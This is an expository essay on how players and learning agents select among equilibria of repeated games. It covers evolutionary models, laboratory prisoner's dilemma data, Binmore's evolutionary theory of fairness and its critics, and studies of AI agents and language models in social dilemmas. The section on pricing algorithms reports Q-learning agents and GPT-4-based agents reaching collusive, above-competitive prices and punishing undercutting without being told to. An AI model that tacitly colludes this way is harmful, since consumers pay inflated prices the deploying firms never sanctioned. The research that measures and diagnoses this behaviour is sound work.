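Evolutionary models replace negotiation with trial and error. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers using any other strategy earns strictly less than the existing members.

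No pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players make no mistakes. For any such strategy, there is another that differs only in its response to moves that nobody in the population makes. The two earn the same payoff, so selection does not remove the second strategy if it appears.

In a population that plays grim trigger at δ = 0.75, nobody defects, so unconditional cooperators can join and earn the same as everyone else. A permanent defector averages 0.5 against grim trigger and 2 against an unconditional cooperator, while the others average 1. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population, defectors earn more than everyone else and spread.

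A population of permanent defectors can erode in the same way. Players who defect first and then copy their opponent's last move behave like the defectors around them. An unconditional cooperator averages 0.5 against a copier, losing 1 in the first round and getting 1 in every later round, and averages −1 against a permanent defector. If copiers have drifted above two thirds of the population, cooperators do better than the 0 that everyone else gets.

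When players occasionally make mistakes, every history sometimes occurs, so responses that would otherwise go unused affect payoffs. In 1990 Fudenberg and Maskin showed that efficient play has an advantage if players occasionally make mistakes, do not discount, and use strategies of limited complexity. Under grim trigger, one mistake leaves a pair at 0 forever. A newcomer could then cooperate once as a signal, and resume cooperation if the other player does the same. Against grim trigger, the signal lowers the newcomer's payoff by 1 in a single round, which does not change its average over an infinite game. Between two newcomers, the signal restores a payoff of 1 in every later round. The argument works against any strategy that gets stuck in an inefficient outcome, because the population cannot punish the signal if payoffs are already as low as its strategy can make them.

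Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar conclusion in 1992 for players who choose the simpler of two strategies when both earn the same. Such players drop any punishment they never use, so grim trigger gives way to unconditional cooperation and then to defection. A strategy can avoid this by defecting in the first round and cooperating only with opponents who do the same, because it then uses its ability to punish from the start.

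Both results depend heavily on the absence of discounting. If players discount, the signal lowers newcomers' payoffs against the existing population, and newcomers who rarely meet one another may not make up the loss. Evolution gives a reason to expect efficient play under certain conditions, but it does not provide a general rule for choosing among the equilibria.

### What people do in the laboratory

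Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled experiments on the prisoner's dilemma from 15 papers, with 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated versions, a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. Subjects played several of these games, usually with a new partner each time. Experiments from the 1970s and 1980s had found only a weak effect of repetition, but their subjects played just one repeated game under each set of conditions. In the pooled data, repetition also had a weak effect in the first game, but a much stronger one after subjects had some practice.

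To compare experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. Then g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are 1 in the standard dilemma. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ ≥ g/(1 + g). This threshold does not depend on ℓ, but subjects cooperated less when ℓ was larger, probably because they could not be sure what their partner would do.

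Risk dominance takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose a player expects the other to choose either grim trigger or permanent defection, with equal probability. Cooperation is risk-dominant if grim trigger is then the best reply, which requires

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the standard dilemma, the threshold is 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect does better by defecting.

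The basin of attraction of "always defect" is the highest probability of facing grim trigger at which defecting is still optimal. If that probability is p, grim trigger averages p − (1 − p)(1 − δ) in the standard dilemma and permanent defection averages 2p(1 − δ). The two are equal at p = (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.75 the basin is 1/3, so a player should cooperate if the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 1/9.

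The table shows how many subjects cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth repeated games.

| Treatments | 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

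With practice, most people stop cooperating where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, as the theory predicts. But where it can be one, about half defect, which contradicts the common assumption that players will find the best equilibrium. Risk dominance predicts behavior somewhat better, but cooperation is not guaranteed even where it is risk dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where the basin of attraction of "always defect" is small. Two thirds of the choices in their data come from their own experiments, but their main results hold without those choices.

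One of the pooled experiments used the standard dilemma at δ = 0.75. An estimated 30% of its subjects always defected, and an estimated 61% played grim trigger or tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When the same researchers doubled g and ℓ to 2, cooperation was still an equilibrium but no longer risk-dominant, and the estimated share of subjects who always defected rose to 64%.

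Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds rather than 5. A few lucky or unlucky encounters could therefore lead similar groups to different equilibria when their initial beliefs are close to the edge of the basin.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, later removed the uncertainty about the partner by telling subjects that they were playing against a computer that used grim trigger. The best choice was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 1/2 and to defect in every round if it was below. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a stronger response to δ than in experiments with human partners. This supports the view that doubts about the partner hold cooperation back. But 52% of the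 subjects cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them money against grim trigger. Some of the variation in the pooled data is therefore probably error.

### Algorithms that set prices

Firms that use pricing software can also end up in different equilibria. They can compete in every round or keep prices high by threatening price wars. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated two competing firms that set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm stored the last round's prices and kept a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on.

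After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the algorithms typically earned 70–90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate except through prices. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting.

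Other economists suspect that high prices can also come from incomplete learning. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting its rivals would be profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that imperfect exploration could explain seemingly collusive outcomes. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied algorithms that could not remember past prices and so could not punish a rival for undercutting. These algorithms could still settle on high prices if they learned only from the prices they had charged. When they also took into account what other prices would have earned, their prices were close to competitive levels.

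The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Better learning should lower prices that are high because the algorithms have not explored enough, but it may only strengthen an equilibrium that rests on punishment. If an algorithm cuts its price after a rival undercuts it, that is evidence of punishment but not proof. One also has to check whether a rival that knew the algorithm's strategy could profit by undercutting it.

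Language models can set prices without long training in a market. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went, and concern about price wars appeared to be part of the reason. The equilibrium such agents reach may therefore depend on phrases their users consider harmless.

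The outcome also depends on how a learning rule measures mistakes. Many rules minimize external regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation in the standard dilemma, external regret is 100, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 200. This measure ignores that a defection would have changed the opponent's later moves. If both players minimize external regret, they end up defecting. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that includes the opponent's reactions, under which two tit-for-tat players have little regret. They prove that players who minimize this measure, or a simplified version of it, can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria.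 Their proofs assume limits on how strongly strategies depend on the distant past.

### A learning rule that favors the worst-off player

Wang and Wu, in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (October 2026), prove which equilibria a particular learning rule selects. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays nearly the best reply to it for a long block of rounds, and then tests the belief against what the others did. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with a small probability that falls as the player's expected payoff rises.

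This probability is a number ξ, between 0 and 1, raised to a power that increases with the player's payoff. Suppose ξ = 0.01 and the power is 2 plus the player's average payoff in the standard dilemma. A player who averages 1 then abandons an accurate belief in about one in a million tests. One who averages 0.2 does so about 40 times as often, and one who averages 0 does so 100 times as often. An arrangement with very unequal payoffs is therefore fragile, because the worse-off player keeps disrupting it however well the other is doing.

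As ξ approaches 0, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest payoff as high as possible. In the standard dilemma with patient players, this points to mutual cooperation, since every other outcome gives at least one player less than 1. The result depends on the assumption that every player's willingness to experiment falls with payoff in the same way. A player who experiments more than the others at the same payoff can shift the outcome in their own favor.

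For firms that choose quantities, the rule selects collusion, even though no firm tries to maximize joint profit. Repeating the competitive equilibrium forever is still an equilibrium, but the firms almost never play it if they are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe one another's output accurately enough. The least profitable firm then earns more than the least profitable firm would in the competitive equilibrium, and identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit possible when they all produce the same amount. A longer memory never lowers the minimum profit that the firms expect under their beliefs.

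The proof makes strong assumptions about the firms. They must know how profits depend on everyone's output, and their observations must be good enough to tell any two rival strategies apart. They must also keep their strategies fixed during the same blocks of rounds and repeatedly restart the game from the beginning to collect data. The number of histories they must track grows quickly with the length of memory. The theorem describes the limit in which experiments become extremely rare, so it does not guarantee that firms starting from a competitive equilibrium would leave it within a realistic time.

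## Fairness as the way to choose: Binmore's social contract and AI agents

Wang and Wu's learning rule favors the worst-off player because dissatisfied players keep experimenting. The economist Ken Binmore expects roughly equal outcomes for a different reason. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he argues that people have a sense of fairness because their ancestors needed a way to choose among the equilibria of repeated games.

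### From the folk theorem to fairness

Binmore's "game of life" covers all the dealings that members of a society have with one another, day after day. A social contract, in his sense, is the set of shared understandings that lets them coordinate in this game. It can last only if it is an equilibrium, because nobody outside the society can enforce it. Police officers and judges are players too, and in the long run they will not do their jobs if doing so is against their interests.

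The folk theorem then allows far too many contracts, and looking only at the efficient ones does not narrow the choice much. In one of Binmore's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but Adam prefers boxing and Eve prefers ballet. If they face this choice repeatedly, always going to the boxing, always going to the ballet and taking turns are all efficient equilibria.

Talking may not get players to an equilibrium, even when they all prefer the same one. Binmore shows this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters, Adam and Eve, get 4 each if they both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever Adam plans to do, he is better off if Eve cooperates. He will therefore promise to cooperate in any case, so Eve learns nothing from his promise.

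A leader could choose an equilibrium for everyone, but Binmore thinks our foraging ancestors had no leaders. His evidence comes from hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, which had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, fairly equally. Their members were not unusually generous. They hid food when they thought they could get away with it, and the group laughed at offenders, then boycotted them, and finally expelled them. Without a leader, any rule for choosing an equilibrium is better than none, just as a rule to drive on the left or on the right is better than no rule. Binmore concludes that fairness norms evolved to make this choice. They don't replace power or self-interest, because they can only pick out arrangements that self-interest already sustains.

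### From food sharing to the veil of ignorance

This explains why people need some norm, but not why they settled on fairness. To explain that, Binmore uses the original position, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Binmore thinks it appeals to people because they already use a rough version of it every day, such as when they share a dish that is too small for everyone.

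Binmore traces the habit to food sharing, which many animals practice. A vampire bat that goes without blood for about sixty hours is likely to die. Hungry bats beg from their roostmates, who sometimes regurgitate blood for them, even for unrelated bats. A bat is much more likely to help one that has helped it before.

Suppose Adam and Eve forage separately, and on some days only one of them finds food. Sharing insures both against hunger, and the folk theorem explains how they can keep such an agreement without a court to enforce it. When they settle how much the lucky one should give, neither knows who will be lucky, so each must consider both roles. They are bargaining behind a kind of veil of ignorance, except that their uncertainty is real rather than imagined.

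In the original position, Adam also has to imagine that he might be Eve. Binmore thinks that family life made this step possible. Evolution favors animals that care about their relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so a full cousin's welfare should count one eighth as much as one's own. People who can already weigh up their own possible futures and count their relatives' welfare only have to combine the two abilities. Early humans then treated some strangers as honorary relatives, perhaps by mistake. Most such mistakes would have harmed the people who made them, but a few would have led to behavior that could last because it was also an equilibrium among strangers. Binmore presents parts of this history as guesses.

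To compare Adam's position with Eve's, people also need a rate of exchange between his gains and hers. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a number called a social index. Within a family, the index depends on how closely people are related. Among strangers, people learn it by imitating those they admire, so it varies between cultures and situations.

### Two ways to divide the gains

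In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) compares two rules that people might agree on behind the veil of ignorance. Let x and y be Adam's and Eve's gains over the status quo, and let a and e be their social indices. The egalitarian rule makes x/a and y/e equal and as large as possible. The utilitarian rule maximizes x/a + y/e.

For example, suppose cooperation can give Adam a gain of x and Eve a gain of y, for any nonnegative x and y satisfying x + 2y = 12. Adam then gets two points less for each extra point Eve gets.

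| | Equal indices | Adam's index tripled |
|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian rule** | Adam 4, Eve 4 | Adam 7.2, Eve 2.4 |
| **Utilitarian rule** | Adam 12, Eve 0 | Adam 0, Eve 6 |

A higher index helps Adam under the egalitarian rule and hurts him under the utilitarian one. Dividing his points by 3 makes each one count for less, so the egalitarian rule gives him more of them to bring him level with Eve. The utilitarian rule gives the points to Eve, because they count for more when she gets them.

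The rule people agree on depends on enforcement. With equal indices, a person behind the veil has an even chance of being Adam or Eve, so the utilitarian division is worth 6 on average and the egalitarian one only 4. People who know that an outside authority will enforce their agreement therefore choose the utilitarian division. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with an argument of this kind, and Rawls avoided the conclusion only by rejecting standard decision theory. Both assumed that people would feel bound by an agreement they had only imagined making.

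Binmore drops that assumption. Without enforcement, whoever turns out to be Eve has no reason to accept 0 when a new draw would be worth 6 on average. In Binmore's theory, anyone who dislikes the result can demand a new draw. Both people accept the result only if neither role is better than the other, and the best such agreement gives them 4 each.

The indices reflect power. According to a result by John Nash, two rational people with equal bargaining skill who negotiated face to face would maximize the product of their gains. In the example, this gives Adam 6 and Eve 3. Binmore expects cultural evolution to adjust the indices until the egalitarian rule gives the same result, which here requires Adam's index to be twice Eve's. Fairness then makes a difference mainly when circumstances change. If a new opportunity allowed any gains with x + y = 12, the old indices would give Adam 8 and Eve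 4, whereas bargaining would give them 6 each.

Psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to share gains in proportion to what they think each person deserves. This fits the egalitarian rule but is weak evidence for the whole theory. Any division that gives both people something satisfies the rule for some pair of indices, so a real test requires measuring or predicting the indices first. Binmore makes one testable prediction, which is that fairness norms in all well-established societies should respond in the same way to changes in need, ability, effort and social status.

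### What critics dispute

In a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that everyday coordination requires an imaginary contract. At a crossroads, Sugden lets the driver who arrived first go first because other drivers expect it. This rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many situations. Once people rely on it, they regard a breach as unfair because it harms them. Binmore agrees that norms usually develop gradually, but he maintains that fairness norms are special. He adds that evolution can imitate rational choice without anyone doing the calculation, since a process that favors higher payoffs stops only at an equilibrium. However, the crossroads has several equilibria, and Binmore does not explain in this reply why evolution would favor the one people would choose behind a veil.

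In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) argues that Binmore's assumption that people care only about themselves and their kin creates a dilemma. If foragers could watch one another closely enough to prevent cheating, they could also have met and bargained, and a sense of fairness would have put them at a disadvantage against hard bargainers. If they could not watch one another that closely, selfish foragers would have cheated. For example, someone who found honey alone in the forest could eat some and hide the rest. Seabright concludes that people evolved a real desire to return kindness and punish cheats, even when doing so left them worse off. A few such people can be enough to curb cheating, because others then benefit from seeming trustworthy.

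In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore replies that fairness evolved before language, when nobody could negotiate. He also argues that monitoring takes almost no effort in a small community, and recalls how much his neighbors in a village enjoyed keeping track of him. The first reply deals with half of the dilemma. The second is less convincing, because neighbors cannot see what a lone forager finds, and Binmore himself reports that foragers hide food.

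The two are closer than they seem, because Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers. In one of his models, eight employers offer wages to nine workers, and each person has a 1-in-8 chance of being a committed reciprocator. That chance is enough to support an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates until the last round.

They disagree more about what experiments show. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger asked members of the Orma, an East African people, to contribute to a common fund, and they gave generously although nobody could punish those who did not. Her assistants had immediately recognized the game as *harambee*, the village collections for projects such as schools, in which villagers punish people who fail to contribute. Binmore concludes that the Orma were following a norm suited to the repeated game they play in real life. He points out that in Western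 experiments about 90% of subjects contribute nothing after practice.

Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable with several players. Binmore answers that Gintis's standard would rule out every pure strategy in a repeated game. He expects populations to drift for long periods among equilibria with the same payoffs. But such drift can undo grim trigger, so it might undo a fair equilibrium too.

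More recently, Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* has questioned the theory's practical use. Binmore hopes that reformers will apply the original position to large social problems, yet he often warns against generalizing from small groups to whole societies. He also does little to compare fairness with markets, hierarchies and other ways to coordinate. Ślepowroński would keep fairness for local disputes and leave many larger tasks to these alternatives.

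Binmore's partial answer in his lecture is that reformers should start with what is feasible and use the standards of comparison people already accept. But those standards may be very unequal. A society that gives Adam three times Eve's index will consider 7.2 and 2.4 fair. The egalitarian result also depends on people being able to reject a bad deal. Seabright suggests that this may explain why so many societies between the foragers and modern times were unequal, since slaves could not walk away.

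### AI agents with different norms

AI agents that interact repeatedly also have many equilibria to choose from, and their developers may give them different ideas of fairness. In 2021 Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and colleagues called this problem "normative disagreement". Until then, researchers had mostly tested cooperative learning algorithms in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. Stastny and colleagues used games with several efficient outcomes, where the players preferred different ones. They trained some agents to aim for the highest total payoff and others to aim for a more equal division, and the agents punished partners who did not follow the same norm.

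Agents cooperated when they shared a norm but often punished each other when their norms differed. In the example above, a utilitarian agent playing for Adam would expect 12 for him and 0 for Eve, while Eve's egalitarian agent would expect 4 for each. Each agent would treat the other's attempt to cooperate as a defection.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to a partner's norm if it was on a list of acceptable ones. This increased cooperation considerably, but agents with a long list let their partners insist on whichever listed norm suits them best, and agents with a short list fail to reach agreement more often.

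Safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in the same year, limit the damage when agents fail to agree. Suppose a clash between Adam's and Eve's agents leads to punishments that leave each owner with −3. The owners can tell their agents to bargain exactly as before, but to return to the status quo of 0 each instead of punishing. This makes each owner better off by 3 if the agents would have clashed and changes nothing if they would have agreed. The owners don't have to know how likely a clash is or agree on what is fair.

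The improvement is safe only if the agents keep making the same demands. If Adam's agent becomes bolder because a clash now costs less, Eve may lose. Owners therefore need a way to check each other's instructions, such as the readable code of program equilibrium. In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved that, under mild assumptions about the beliefs of players who submit such programs, each player prefers a program that will renegotiate a bad outcome, at least until that player gets the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. They also proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this payoff. In the example it is 0 for both players, so renegotiation removes the loss of 3 but does not guarantee any of the gains from cooperation, and the agents still need some other way to choose a point on the line.

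### Language models in social dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate when the rules make cooperation rational. They used six models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and told each to maximize its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's price. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions.

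The researchers compared one-off games with several setups meant to support cooperation. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, they changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. The models could also hand their decision to a mediator or sign a contract that required payments for certain actions. They proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

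The table shows average payoffs, not cooperation rates, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the record of partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
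| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can each support complete cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium in every case. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models play. The last column is encouraging, but the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models and does not let any of them learn a new strategy.

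Some of the behavior is hard to explain as equilibrium play. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect from the folk theorem.

In a version of the Stag Hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the equilibrium that both players prefer. Simpler learning programs have a similar weakness. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that when such programs learn independently and make random errors, they end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs. In Binmore's Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant choice is not to cooperate, because it yields 2.5 on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or not, while cooperating yields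 2.

CoopEval provides little evidence about fairness. In all four dilemmas, full cooperation gives every player the same payoff, so cooperative models have an obvious outcome to aim for. In their written reasoning, the models mostly referred to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, and almost never to inequality or social norms. This may only reflect their instructions.

### People playing with an AI

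Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people who played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas between March and June 2026. After each round, the chance of another was 0.8. Most people played against GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. Some of them could chat with it before each game or before every round, and others could not chat. Another group played against other people, with chat before every round.

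| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | about 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games under every condition, so the chat mainly changed what people did, probably by changing what they expected. With these payoffs, the basin of attraction of "always defect" is only about 27%, so even modest trust in the AI would have justified cooperating. Many people who could not chat seem to have been too pessimistic about the AI.

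In this experiment, people kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Promises were a good guide to what people would do, even though Binmore's argument about the Stag Hunt shows that rationality alone gives no reason to believe them.

The effect of chat is large, but the comparison with human partners is less reliable. The sessions without chat and those in which people played each other took place in Birmingham, and the others in Lancaster. People also had 40 seconds to chat with each other, but 120 seconds to chat with the AI before every round. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the change of location to matter, but it could explain part of the 8-percentage-point gap.

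### What a cooperation rate leaves out

A high cooperation rate shows that players have avoided permanent defection, but not which equilibrium they are in, or whether they are in one at all. As long as nobody defects, grim trigger, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same behavior, although a selfish partner could exploit only unconditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people who could chat before every round cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% of those paired with another person. They caution that defections were too rare to separate the strategies cleanly. Researchers can learn more by making one player defect and observing the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing algorithms.

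The cooperation rate is also a poor measure of how players divide the gains. In the standard dilemma, the rate is 80% if two players cooperate together in 80% of rounds and defect together in the rest, and each then averages 0.8 per round. The rate is also 80% if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in 40% of rounds, but then player 1 averages 1.4 and player 2 averages 0.2.

To test Binmore's theory, researchers would need games with many efficient outcomes, such as the example with x + 2y = 12, and an independent measure of the players' social indices. They could then change what each player can gain and see whether players at first keep the old proportions and later move toward the division that bargaining would produce.
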